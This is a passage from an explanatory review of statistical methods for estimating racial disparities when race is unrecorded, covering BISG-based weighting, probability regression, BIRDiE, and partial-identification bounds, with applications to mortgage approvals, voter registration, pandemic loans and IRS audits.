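When the proxy is weak, even a small direct effect of place can make the slope less accurate than the weighted estimate. Suppose a lender approves members of *a* 20 points more often than their neighbors from *b*, and approves each group *h* points more often in the rich neighborhood than in the poor one. If the rich neighborhood is 70% *a* and the poor one 30%, the weighted estimate understates the overall gap by 16.8 points whatever *h* is, while the slope overstates it by 2.1 × *h*. The slope therefore has the larger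 error once *h* exceeds 8 points. If the neighborhoods are instead 95% and 5% *a*, the slope has the larger error only when *h* exceeds 18 points.

This helps explain why Baines and Courchane overstated the Black-white gap when they regressed mortgage rates on BISG probabilities. They had not adjusted for credit scores, so if borrowers in mostly Black areas tended to pay more, whatever their own race, that would have increased the slope.

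Fisher and colleagues describe a 2021 simulation by Richard Pace of Pace Analytics that produced the same contrast. In one version, Pace added a fee based directly on the borrower's race, and the regression on BISG probabilities appeared to estimate the difference in fees without bias. In the other, the fee depended on the median income of the borrower's census block group, and the estimate was materially biased. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the bias arose because location now directly affected the fee. Everyone in a block group paid the same fee, as in Table A, so weighting would have been better.

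The North Carolina premiums are a similar case because within a ZIP code they vary only with age and gender. The weighted estimator should come fairly close to the true gaps if the probabilities are calibrated, while the slope should exaggerate the Black-white gap. Xin and colleagues tested only labels, not these two estimators.

### Controls and the probabilities

Adding controls to a probability regression can remove some of the direct effect of place. If people in poor areas pay more only because they have lower credit scores, holding the score constant removes that effect.

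But controls also make calibration harder. The probabilities have to be right among people with the same name, address and score or income, and BISG uses only the name and address. Suppose the two surnames in the earlier example are 80% and 20% Black overall, but 60% and 10% Black among high-income applicants. Suppose also that the lender's approval rate in this income group is 20 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants. The approval rates for the two surnames then differ by 20 × 0.5, or 10 points. The regression divides this by the 60-point difference in the BISG probabilities and estimates a gap of 16.7 points instead of 20.

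The slope is wrong because income changes the probability of being Black more for some surnames than for others. This is likely under Bayes' rule, which moves a probability near 50% much further than one near 0% or 100%. If income changed the Black share of every surname by the same number of percentage points, the income coefficient would absorb the change and the slope would still be right.

### The conditions for a reliable slope

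Fisher and colleagues set out conditions under which probability regression gives the correct approval rate for each group:

- The probabilities are calibrated for the lender's applicants.
- Among people of the same race, approval is unrelated to whatever the proxy uses, such as surname and address.
- The probabilities vary enough, and in enough different ways, to tell the groups apart.
- The applications are independent draws from the same population.

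They prove that the estimates are then unbiased at any sample size and converge to the true rates as the sample grows. The proof extends the straight-line argument above to more than two groups.

They also offer a maximum likelihood version, which finds the approval rates between 0% and 100% that make the lender's actual decisions most probable. This avoids impossible results like 175%, but it can also hide the fact that the estimate is wrong. On Tables A and C, it gives 100% for *a* and 0% for *b*. Those rates are possible, but the disparity of 100 percentage points is still far too large.

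In practice, the probabilities may barely vary enough. If everyone has almost the same probabilities, tiny changes in the approval data produce large changes in the estimated rates. Fisher and colleagues recommend checking the condition number, a standard measure of this instability, before trusting any estimate.

These regressions treat the race probabilities as known, although the tables behind them contain sampling error. Fisher and colleagues cite *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) for the finding that this uncertainty is usually unimportant with BISG, and that bias is probably the main source of error. A narrow margin of error around a slope is therefore weak evidence that the slope is right.

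In a simulation with five races, five surnames and five places, the regression estimates approached the true approval rates as the sample grew to 50,000, while the thresholded, highest-probability and weighted estimates converged to wrong values. Fisher and colleagues then let one of the five places affect approval directly. The regression was more sensitive to this than the other methods, and a direct effect of about 30 points made it the least accurate. That figure depends on the simulation's highly informative names and places. With the 70% and 30% neighborhoods, it was 8 points.

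### Leaving out the address

Since the main threat comes from the direct effect of place, Fisher and colleagues propose a proxy that uses only the surname. This proxy, which they call Bayes Rule on Surname, is P(*r* | *s*) with the group shares adjusted to fit the applicants. The regression then requires only that surname be unrelated to approval among people of the same race.

This is a weaker requirement, but it can still fail. Asian Americans named Gupta, for example, may have different incomes from those named Lee. A surname can then predict approval among Asian applicants even if lenders ignore it. The same is true of Black applicants if those with distinctive surnames tend to live in poorer areas.

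The surname-only proxy also discards the address, which best separates Black from white Americans. In the Los Angeles mortgage test, the condition number was about 30 with surnames alone and 10 with BISG. Estimates from surnames alone therefore vary more from sample to sample. Fisher and colleagues suggest them as a fallback for large files where place is likely to matter. BIRDiE, a method from McCartan and colleagues, keeps the address and handles its direct effect in another way.

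### Adjusting the group shares for income

To adjust the group shares without using the Los Angeles applicants' reported race, Fisher and colleagues estimated the shares from the applicants' incomes. Census survey tables give the racial mix of the area's households in each income band. The researchers averaged these mixes, weighting each band by its share of the applications:

P(*r*) = Σ (share of applications in income band) × (share of group *r* in that band).

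About half the applications came from borrowers with incomes of $200,000 or more, and 10% from those with $75,000 or less. The adjustment therefore moved the estimated shares toward the makeup of the area's richest households.

| Group | Area's population | Adjusted for income | Actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 28.3% | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| Hispanic | 45.1% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 16.8% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
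| Black | 6.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Other | 3.7% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

The adjustment nearly corrected the white share and removed most of the error in the Hispanic share. It slightly worsened the Asian share, which was still only half the true figure, and made the "other" share far too high. Income explains only part of who applies for a mortgage.

### The Los Angeles test

Fisher and colleagues report that in the Los Angeles test, the weighted estimator using the area's racial makeup had a typical error of 10.6 percentage points in the ratio of Black to white approval rates. Probability regression with income-adjusted shares reduced the error to 2.2 points.

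This comparison changes both the estimator and the group shares, and both changes helped, so regression accounts for only part of the improvement. All the regression methods that used BISG had smaller errors than weighting or labels. Their results also improved markedly when the researchers replaced the area's racial makeup with the income-adjusted shares. Ordinary regression, maximum likelihood and the simplest version of BIRDiE gave almost the same results here.

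The regression methods were most accurate with the income-adjusted shares, more so even than with the applicants' actual racial makeup. Since the adjusted shares were clearly wrong for several groups, part of the accuracy probably came from errors that happened to cancel. An auditor who used the same adjustment in another city could not count on the errors cancelling there.

The test also satisfied one of the method's main assumptions by design, because the randomly drawn surnames could not be related to approval among people of the same race. Fisher and colleagues drew them from the same census table that they used to calculate the probabilities, so the table was exactly right for these applicants. The addresses were real, so the test shows that place did not badly distort the estimates in this file. The surname-only proxy had larger errors than BISG, but Fisher and colleagues acknowledge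 that varying only the surnames between repetitions favored methods that also use the address.

The three authors, all affiliated with Stratyfy, recommend the approach to financial institutions and regulators as ready for use. A test by other researchers using applicants' real surnames would be stronger evidence.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that failing to detect a real disparity harms society and the lender more than a false alarm that leads to a closer look. On that view, an auditor screening many lenders might accept a slope that tends to overstate the disparity when place affects the outcome. The argument is weaker if the estimate determines how much a lender has to pay, because the lender then pays for the error before anyone takes a closer look.

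## Comparing surnames within one place to recover the disparity

Probability regression fails when place affects the outcome among people of the same race. McCartan and colleagues deal with this by comparing people with different surnames in the same place. They assume that among people of the same race in the same place, surname does not predict the outcome. If so, outcomes within a place differ between surnames only because the surnames have different racial makeups, and an auditor can use those differences to estimate the disparity between races.

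### Two surnames in one neighborhood

Suppose 200 people in one neighborhood apply for loans. All are Black or white, and they share two equally common surnames. People with the first surname have an 80% probability of being Black, and the lender approves 62% of them. People with the second have a 20% probability of being Black, and the lender approves 68%. If *B* and *W* are the approval rates for Black and white applicants, then

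0.8*B* + 0.2*W* = 62% and 0.2*B* + 0.8*W* = 68%.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.6 × (*W* − *B*) = 6 points, so the gap is 10 points. The only solution is 60% for Black applicants and 70% for white applicants. The weighted estimator gives 63.2% and 66.8%, a gap of 3.6 points.

With six racial groups, the auditor needs at least six surnames whose racial mixes differ enough for the equations to have a single solution. Most places have far more surnames, and each one adds an equation. No set of rates will fit them all exactly, so the auditor finds the best fit with a probability regression limited to that place. In statistical terms, surname is an instrumental variable for race, meaning it helps predict race but affects the outcome only through race.

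### From one neighborhood to the whole file

The auditor repeats this in every place and averages the results, using the share of each group that lives there:

approval rate of group *r* = Σ P(*g* | *r*) × (approval rate of group *r* in place *g*).

In Table C, the lender favors both group *a* and the rich neighborhood, and the true disparity is 30 points. Suppose that in both neighborhoods 80% of group *a* and 20% of group *b* share one surname, and everyone else shares another.

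| Neighborhood and surname | People | Share in group *a* | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, first surname | 62 | 90.3% | 49 (79.0%) |
| Rich, second surname | 38 | 36.8% | 28 (73.7%) |
| Poor, first surname | 38 | 63.2% | 10 (26.3%) |
| Poor, second surname | 62 | 9.7% | 13 (21.0%) |

Solving the equations gives approval rates of 80% for *a* and 70% for *b* in the rich neighborhood, and 30% and 20% in the poor one. Since 70% of *a* and 30% of *b* live in the rich neighborhood, the overall rates are 65% and 35%, which match the true rates. With the same probabilities, the weighted estimator gives a disparity of 24 points. A single regression across both neighborhoods gives 57 points, because it counts the advantage of living in the rich neighborhood as an effect of race.

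### Two competing assumptions

The weighted estimator and the surname comparison each require a different variable to be irrelevant.

| | Weighted estimator | Surname comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Race doesn't matter among people with the same name and place | Surname doesn't matter among people of the same race and place |
| Applied to party registration | Black and white voters named Smith in one area are equally likely to be Democrats | White voters named Smith and Thomas in one area are equally likely to be Democrats |
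| Suitable case | A manager reacts to names and addresses on applications but knows nothing else related to race | A manager reviews applications with the names removed |
| Typical failure | Race is related to income, wealth or treatment in ways that name and address don't capture | The decision-maker reacts to the name, or the name reveals national origin |

The two methods nearly always give different answers. McCartan and colleagues prove that within any one place, the methods agree only if the proxy separates the groups perfectly or the weighted estimator finds no difference between the groups. The auditor can't use the lender's data to choose between the methods, because the assumptions behind both involve each applicant's unknown race.

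Knowing how the lender makes decisions can help an auditor choose between the two assumptions. Many automated credit models don't use names, which rules out direct discrimination by surname. But they use income and credit history, which an auditor can rarely build into the proxy. For such a lender, the surname assumption is probably the better one, unless surnames are related to credit history among people of the same race in the same place.

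### How BIRDiE works

Separate regressions become unreliable in places with few applicants. In a census tract with a dozen applicants, one of them probably Black, the regression could return an approval rate of 140% or −30%. McCartan and colleagues therefore built BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), a model that allows only rates between 0% and 100% and can share information between places.

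The model takes proxy probabilities, usually from BISG, as input. The auditor chooses how the outcome rates may vary across places. The simplest version gives each race one rate for all places, which discards the comparison within places. The "saturated" version estimates a separate rate for each race in each place. The "mixed" version also lets rates vary but pulls those in places with little data toward the overall pattern. It can use facts about each place, such as its racial makeup, to improve the estimates.

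To fit the model, the program uses the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

- It updates each person's race probabilities with the outcome. The new probability for group *r* is proportional to the original proxy probability times the current estimate of how often members of *r* in that place have that person's outcome.
- It recalculates the outcome rates, using the updated probabilities as weights.

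In the two-surname neighborhood, the program might start from the weighted estimates, which give a gap of 3.6 points. It then slightly lowers the probability that an approved applicant with the first surname is Black, and slightly raises it for a refused one. Weighting with these new probabilities gives a gap of 5.9 points. The gap grows to 7.4 points after the second round and 9.9 after the tenth, and settles at 10.

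| Applicant | Original probability of being Black | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| First surname, approved | 80% | 77% |
| First surname, refused | 80% | 84% |
| Second surname, approved | 20% | 18% |
| Second surname, refused | 20% | 25% |

These small changes correct the weighted estimator because the probabilities now account for the outcome, as in contextual BISG. BIRDiE gets these probabilities from differences between surnames, so it does not need a file of people whose race is known.

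The same procedure can estimate an adjusted disparity. To compare applicants with similar credit scores, an auditor can treat each combination of score band and decision as a separate outcome, such as "high score, approved". BIRDiE estimates how common each combination is in each racial group. Dividing the share of a group that has a high score and was approved by the share that has a high score gives the group's approval rate in that score band. The auditor can also run BIRDiE on the scores first, then use the updated race probabilities in a second run on the decisions. Both approaches require scores and decisions to be unrelated to surname among people of the same race in the same place.

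### Party registration in North Carolina

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on the party registration of one million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They drew the sample from the October 2022 voter file after excluding the 22% of records that had no race listed or that they could not match to a commercial file with exact locations. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters.

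The table gives the published article's estimates with county-level BISG. The block-level estimates come from an earlier version that McCartan and colleagues released in April 2024, with slightly different model settings.

| Method | Gap, county-level BISG | Gap, block-level BISG |
|---|---|---|
| Reported race | 54.6 points | 54.6 points |
| Weighted estimator | 16.8 | 24.1 |
| Highest-probability rule | 26.5 | 32.5 |
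| BIRDiE, saturated | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| BIRDiE, mixed | 48.8 | 48.5 |

The published article calls the weighted estimator, which gave 16.8, the most popular existing estimator, but elsewhere it describes assigning people to groups as the more common practice. BIRDiE's error was 5.8 points, which was 85% lower than the weighted estimator's 37.8 and 79% lower than the error of the highest-probability rule.

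Using blocks instead of counties reduced the weighted estimator's error by about seven points but hardly changed BIRDiE's. BIRDiE's total error across all parties and racial groups was generally about a third of the highest-probability rule's and a quarter of the weighted estimator's. It did better than both whether the researchers used counties, ZIP codes, census tracts or blocks. An auditor with poor address data may therefore lose little accuracy by using larger areas, provided the probabilities are well calibrated.

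Party registration is a favorable test for BIRDiE. Black and white Southerners with the same surname in the same county often belong to different parties, which violates the weighted estimator's assumption about as badly as any outcome could. Surname also adds little to a prediction of party once race is known. BIRDiE's advantage may be smaller for loan approvals, where the racial gap among neighbors is usually narrower. Even in this test, the methods' errors differed less for Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters than for Black voters.

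### When a surname reveals more than race

Discrimination by name directly violates BIRDiE's assumption. Suppose the lender in the two-surname neighborhood also approves everyone with the first surname 3 percentage points less often, whatever their race. Eighty of the 100 Black applicants and 20 of the 100 white applicants have that surname, so the true approval rates fall to 57.6% for Black applicants and 69.4% for white applicants, a gap of 11.8 points. The approval rates for the two surnames are now 59% and 68%, and the equations estimate the gap as 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 points. A political campaign that uses surnames to decide which voters to contact would cause the same problem in a study of turnout.

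Differences by national origin within a race can bias the estimates. Asian Americans named Gupta and Nguyen may have very different incomes even if they live in the same ZIP code. BIRDiE's equations use one rate for all Asian residents of a place, so this difference can appear in the estimates as a difference between races.

To check for it, McCartan and colleagues sort surnames into groups associated with different origins and add the group to the model. Surname then has to be irrelevant only among people of the same race, place and surname group. For North Carolina, they made nine groups using a sample of the 1930 census and a list of about 3,000 Asian surnames.

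The assumption did not hold exactly. Voters with names such as Smith, Williams and Brown were more likely to be Republicans than others of the same race in the same county, while voters with names typical of European immigrants were less likely to be. But most of the correlations were only around 0.01. Adding the surname groups changed the estimated registration rates by 1.0 point on average and 3.6 points at most.

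This check can detect only differences that the surname groups capture, and these groups were crude. The South Asian group included Wilson and Thomas, and the Southeast Asian and Pacific group included Miller and Martin. North Carolina also has few Asian voters, so its data provide little evidence about the group for which national origin probably matters most.

### An outside test on pandemic loans

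Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, found this weakness in data on small-business lending. They studied 267,212 Paycheck Protection Program loans whose borrowers had reported their race. Everyone in the file had received a loan, so the outcome was whether it came from an online "fintech" lender. By their count, 37.5% of Black, 30.2% of Asian, 26.5% of Hispanic and 8.8% of white borrowers got their loans from fintech lenders.

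They ran BIRDiE with surnames and ZIP codes and compared it with six methods that label each borrower with the most probable group.

| Gap in use of fintech lenders | True size | BIRDiE's rank out of seven | Most accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black–white | 28.6 points | 1 | BIRDiE |
| Hispanic–white | 17.6 | 2 | ZIP code alone |
| Black–Hispanic | 11.0 | 2 | NamePrism |
| Asian–white | 21.4 | 4 | BIFSG |
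| Black–Asian | 7.3 | 4 | NamePrism |
| Asian–Hispanic | 3.7 | 4 | Surname alone |

BIRDiE's estimates were within a few points of the true values for the three gaps that do not involve Asian borrowers. Labels from BISG, BIFSG and a machine-learning tool called Zest Race Predictor gave the wrong sign for the Asian–Hispanic gap, and BIFSG labels also gave the wrong sign for the Black–Hispanic gap.

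Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez attribute BIRDiE's weaker results for Asian borrowers to differences by country of origin. This explanation fits the theory, but they did not test it by adding surname groups to the model, which would have shown whether adding them improves the results.

The ranks warrant some caution because a method can get a gap right by luck. NamePrism had the smallest error for two of the three gaps between Black borrowers and another group, yet it labeled only 3% of borrowers Black when 24% were. The study also compares BIRDiE with labels but not with the weighted estimator. Most borrowers in the program never reported their race, so those in the test may differ from the rest.

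The Los Angeles mortgage test by Fisher and colleagues covered approvals, but it used randomly drawn surnames and the simplest version of BIRDiE. None of these tests shows how well the full model estimates racial gaps in a lender's approvals when applicants' surnames are real.

### Uninformative surnames and wrong probabilities

The surname comparison works poorly where surnames are weak predictors of race. If the two surnames in the example had probabilities of 55% and 45% instead of 80% and 20%, the auditor would divide the difference in approval rates by 0.1 instead of 0.6. A chance difference of one point would then move the estimated gap by 10 points instead of 1.7, and the 3-point penalty for a surname would add 30 points.

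To detect this, McCartan and colleagues compare the variance of an estimate with the variance it would have if everyone's race were known. In the example, the variance is 1.9 times as large with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and about 50 times as large with 55% and 45%. In North Carolina, surnames were most informative about Hispanic voters and least informative about Native American voters and those in the "other" category. The measure detects only random error, so it does not detect discrimination by name.

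BIRDiE also needs calibrated probabilities, but some errors move its estimate in the opposite direction from the weighted estimate. Suppose the correct probabilities for the two surnames are 80% and 20%, but the auditor uses 70% and 30%. Dividing the 6-point difference in approval rates by 0.4 gives a gap of 15 points instead of 10, while the weighted estimate falls from 3.6 points to 2.4. If the auditor's probabilities are too extreme, the surname comparison understates the gap. An error that raises every surname's Black probability by the same number of points doesn't change the estimated gap within a place, because that estimate depends only on the differences between surnames.

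The independence assumption behind BISG is one source of such errors. Chasalow and colleagues measured how far it fails in the Florida and North Carolina voter files. In *ℓBISG*, they report that differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation in surname embeddings within a racial group, beyond what chance would produce. For most groups, the estimated disparities became less accurate as this figure rose. When they gave BIRDiE probabilities based on name lists instead of census surname tables, the estimates were nearly identical. (Kosuke Imai is an author of both methods, so this is not an independent check of BIRDiE.)

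McCartan and colleagues derive formulas for how errors in the probabilities affect the estimates. An auditor can also rerun the model with altered probabilities to see how much the estimated disparity changes. Adding first names does not clearly improve the estimates. Parents choose first names, and their choices may reflect income or education, so a first name is more likely than a surname to predict the outcome among people of the same race.

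### Who claims the mortgage interest deduction

The study's main application was to US income tax. Homeowners can deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income if they itemize their deductions, which only about 10% of taxpayers do. The deduction cost the government about $25 billion in 2019. Researchers are not allowed to link the study's tax returns to Census Bureau records of individuals' race, so they had to infer race.

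McCartan and colleagues used a random 10% sample of 2019 tax returns (17,145,898 returns). They calculated BISG probabilities from the main filer's surname and ZIP code area, using the surname alone for about 3.4 million returns whose location they could not determine. The outcome had 11 levels, one for no deduction and ten for equal-sized bands of the amount claimed. The model estimated separate rates for each race in census areas larger than ZIP code areas, so that each area had enough returns.

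| Group | Share claiming the deduction | Average among claimants | Average across all filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.6% | $13,500 | $1,400 |
| Black | 6.5% | $9,700 | $600 |
| Hispanic | 4.6% | $13,000 | $600 |
| Asian | 12% | $17,300 | $2,100 |

Black and Hispanic filers deduct the same average amount overall. Hispanic filers claim less often than Black filers, but those who do claim deduct much more than Black claimants and nearly as much as white claimants.

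The researchers then estimated how many people in each group would claim if its mortgage holders claimed at the same rate as white mortgage holders. The lower share of Black filers with a mortgage was enough to explain their lower claim rate. The claim rate for Hispanic filers was 2.5 percentage points lower than their share with a mortgage would predict, and the rate for Asian filers was higher than predicted. These comparisons rest on the 2010 census, which counts homeowners by race but not mortgages by race, so the shares with a mortgage are estimates too.

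None of these figures can be checked against reported race, because there is none. The gaps between white, Black and Hispanic filers are the kind that BIRDiE estimated well in the loan data. The figures for Asian filers are less certain because of differences by national origin.

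## Reporting a range instead of one number

The weighted estimator, probability regression and BIRDiE each produce a single disparity estimate by relying on an assumption the auditor cannot check. Partial identification makes weaker assumptions, or none, and reports every disparity that is consistent with the data.

### Why the data leave the disparity open

An auditor usually has two sources: the lender's file, which links names and addresses to decisions, and census tables, which link names and addresses to race. Neither source links race to decisions. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that many different disparities fit such data equally well, however large both sources are. The only exception is when names and addresses perfectly predict either race or the decision.

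Among people with the same proxy information, the auditor knows *p*, the share who belong to group *a*, and *y*, the share whom the lender approves, but not *j*, the share who both belong to *a* and get approved. The most the auditor can say is that

max(0, *p* + *y* − 1) ≤ *j* ≤ min(*p*, *y*).

The approved members of *a* cannot outnumber the members of *a* or the approvals. If *p* and *y* add up to more than 100%, some members of *a* must have been approved.

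Table C, in which the lender favors both group *a* and the rich neighborhood, has a true disparity of 30 points. An auditor who knows only each neighborhood's racial shares and approvals can work out these limits:

| Neighborhood | Members of *a* | Approvals | Fewest approvals for *a* | Most approvals for *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich (100 people) | 70 | 77 | 47 | 70 |
| Poor (100 people) | 30 | 23 | 0 | 23 |
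| Both | 100 | 100 | 47 | 93 |

In the rich neighborhood, the approval rate for *a* is between 67% and 100%. In the poor one, it is between 0% and 77%. Overall, *a* receives 47 to 93 of the 100 approvals, and *b* receives the remaining 53 to 7. Each group has 100 members, so the disparity can range from −6 to 86 points.

The weighted estimate of 21.6 points and the thresholded estimate of 54 points both lie inside this range. The regression slope of 135 points lies outside it, so an auditor can at least use the range to detect an impossible estimate.

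The range would be just as wide for a lender with two million applicants in the same proportions, so it is not a margin of error. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, and Kallus and colleagues show how to calculate confidence intervals that allow for it. The range also depends on the proxy probabilities being correct. If the census tables describe people unlike the lender's applicants, the true disparity may lie outside the range.

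### What narrows the range

The range narrows when either race or the outcome can be predicted more accurately. In Table A, everyone in the rich neighborhood gets a loan and nobody in the poor one does, so *a* must receive exactly 70 approvals. The range shrinks to the correct disparity of 40 points, even though the auditor cannot tell who belongs to which group.

Adding the two surnames from the previous section to Table C narrows its range to between −6 and 58 points. In the poor neighborhood, for instance, only 6 people with the second surname belong to *a*, so at most 6 of that surname's 13 approvals can have gone to *a*. The lower end stays at −6 because the smallest possible number of approvals for *a* is still 47.

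An assumption about the direction of the disparity can raise the lower end of the range. If members of *a* do at least as well as members of *b* with the same surname and address, the disparity is at least the weighted estimate, which is 24 points using surnames, so the range becomes 24 to 58 points.

Kallus and colleagues consider a different assumption, that the racial makeup of approved applicants, and that of refused applicants, each change only gradually with a proxy such as income. They tested their ranges on 14,903 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, made by white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They used county, income, or both as proxies.

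When the researchers compared each racial group with the other two combined, every range contained the true disparity, but none ruled out zero. County was more informative than income, and adding income to county barely helped. With income alone and the gradual-change assumption, the researchers could conclude that white applicants had a higher approval rate than Black applicants or about the same one. They could not determine the size of any gap, or the direction of the gap between white and Asian applicants. They had also made the assumption as strict as the data allowed, and the true pattern may be less smooth.

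Counties are large and the records had no surnames, so this was a hard test. Ranges based on surnames and block groups should be narrower, but the experiment does not show by how much.

### Ranges for error rates

An algorithm may select two groups equally often and still make more mistakes about one of them. For an algorithm that recommends drug doses, an auditor might compare each group's true positive rate, which is the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the algorithm recommends one. Without data on race, the auditor doesn't know how many patients in each group need a high dose, or for how many of those the algorithm recommends it.

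Suppose 100 patients have the same proxy information and 95 belong to *a*. Fifty patients need the high dose, and the algorithm finds 40 and misses 10. Since only five patients belong to *b*, at least 35 of the 40 and at least 5 of the 10 must belong to *a*. The true positive rate for *a* is therefore between 35 ÷ (35 + 10), or 78%, and 40 ÷ (40 + 5), or 89%. But the rate for *b* can be anything from 0% to 100%, so a proxy can be right about nearly everyone without narrowing the range for a small group.

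Kallus and colleagues applied such bounds to 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between people. Doctors had established each patient's correct dose over several weeks, and the researchers built an algorithm to predict whether that dose exceeded 35 milligrams a week. They used the patient's other medications, two genes that affect the dose, or both as proxies for race.

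The genes alone were enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm found a smaller share of Asian patients than of other patients. With medications added, the range also showed that this share, the true positive rate, was higher for Black patients than for the other two groups combined. No proxy resolved the comparison between white and Black patients. The genes are far more informative than the proxies in the mortgage test because they are related to both race and the correct dose.

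### A bracket from two estimators

Bounds without assumptions are especially uninformative for rare outcomes. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 0.53% of individual returns for 2014. If 12.2% of taxpayers are Black and nothing else is known, the audit rate for Black taxpayers could be anything from zero to 4.3%. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues report in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024) that even with names and addresses, such bounds could not show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others.

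They therefore used the weighted estimate and the regression slope as the two ends of a narrower range. Let *A* be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and let *p* be a calibrated probability of membership. In large samples,

- weighted estimate = true disparity − average Cov(*Y*, *A* | *p*) ÷ Var(*A*),
- slope = true disparity + average Cov(*Y*, *p* | *A*) ÷ Var(*p*).

The first covariance is positive if members have the outcome more often than nonmembers with the same probability. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the outcome becomes more common as the probability rises. If both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the slope too high, so the true disparity lies between them. If both are negative, the weighted estimate is the upper bound and the slope is the lower bound.

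The first formula is close to the one Chen and colleagues derived, but it compares people with the same probability instead of the same name and address. This makes the covariance much easier to estimate, because few people share both a name and a neighborhood.

In Table C with surnames, both covariances are positive, and the true disparity of 30 points lies between the two estimates, 24 and 57. In Table B the signs differ, and the true disparity of 10 points is below both estimates.

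### Tax audits of Black and non-Black Americans

Elzayn and colleagues analyzed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,627 audits. They used BIFSG with census block groups to estimate the probability that the main filer was Black. For the 27% of returns without a usable first name, surname or location, they used the information they had.

To check the signs of the two covariances, Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included reported race. The researchers sorted these taxpayers into 100 groups by their estimated probability of being Black. Within the groups, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others on average, so the first covariance was positive. Among taxpayers of the same race, audit rates rose with the estimated probability, so the second was positive too. Both results were statistically significant and held when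 the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the country. Matches with voter files in six other states gave similar results.

Nationally, the weighted estimator put the audit rate at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The slope was 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The results changed little when the researchers used location alone, dropped returns with missing information or corrected the probabilities. They cite a 2024 working paper by Derby, Dowd and Mortenson that confirmed the disparity among residents of certain tax-subsidized apartments.

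Most of the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others involved the earned income tax credit (EITC), which low- and middle-income workers can receive even if they owe no income tax. The IRS audited 1.45% of returns claiming the credit and 0.31% of other returns. Black taxpayers' higher rate of claiming the credit explained only about a fifth of the overall gap. Differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants explained 70% to 73%, though this share ranged from 32% to 83% under other ways of dividing up the gap. Among claimants, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate for others.

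For taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the estimated gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 points. The upper figure is doubtful because the sign of the second covariance was unclear for this group, and in the North Carolina sample the true gap was slightly larger than the slope.

### How the selection algorithm produced the gap

An automated program that does not use race selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns. To find out why it selected so many Black claimants, Elzayn and colleagues used the results of IRS research audits of randomly chosen taxpayers. These audits show what kinds of errors people make, including taxpayers whom the program would not have selected.

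The researchers then simulated four ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants for audit. The table gives weighted estimates.

| Returns selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most underpaid tax from any source | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underpaid tax, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
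| Largest overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the algorithm is designed to detect. An estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns had errors about which children the taxpayer may claim, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. Such errors can lead to large overclaimed credits. The claimants who underpaid most were usually business owners who had hidden so much income that they appeared to qualify for the credit. They were disproportionately not Black. Government documents describe the main EITC audit program as a search for people who do not qualify for such credits, and the simulated model designed to find them came closest to the actual audit rates.

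Prediction errors probably added to the gap, since selecting claimants by predicted overclaimed credits picked more Black claimants than selecting by the actual amounts. One possible reason is that birth records more often lacked the father's identity for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

Looking for all underpaid tax at the same audit rate would raise the IRS's examination costs almost tenfold, but the extra underpaid tax it uncovered would exceed the extra cost. Examining an EITC return with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns.

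The IRS accepted the main finding. In May 2023, Commissioner Daniel Werfel told senators that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at disproportionately high rates (WRVO, 2023). That September, the IRS (2023) told Congress that its internal work had validated the study's general findings and that the number of EITC audits was a major cause of the disparity. By then it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it was testing two other ways of selecting EITC cases. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers* reports that Werfel later said the agency had acted to "dramatically reduce" the number of these audits.

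### Trying out different amounts of error

In a sensitivity analysis, an auditor assumes different amounts of error in the proxy and recalculates the result for each. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues developed a version for medical algorithms in *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024). Their measures include the false negative rate, the share of people with a condition whom the algorithm misses.

Let *F* be the false negative rate for all patients, *W* the weighted estimate for one group, and *s* the group's share of people with the condition. Let *e*₁ be the average of (proxy probability − actual membership) among the patients the algorithm misses, and *e*₂ the same average among those it finds. Then

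error in *W* = [(1 − *W*) × *F* × *e*₁ − *W* × (1 − *F*) × *e*₂] ÷ *s*.

Suppose *F* is 20%, *W* is 25% and *s* is 10%. If the probabilities are on average 1 percentage point too high for both missed patients and the others, *W* is too low by only half a point. If they are on average 1 point too high for missed patients and 1 point too low for the others, *W* is 3.5 points too high. The error in *W* therefore depends heavily on whether the proxy's errors are related to the algorithm's errors.

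Wastvedt and colleagues applied the method to SCORE, a tool for deciding which women should get a bone density test for osteoporosis. They rebuilt it with Medicare records and used BISG and a version of BIFSG to estimate its error rates by race for 100,000 women. They then assumed that the estimated group shares were wrong by a relative 5%, 10% or 20%.

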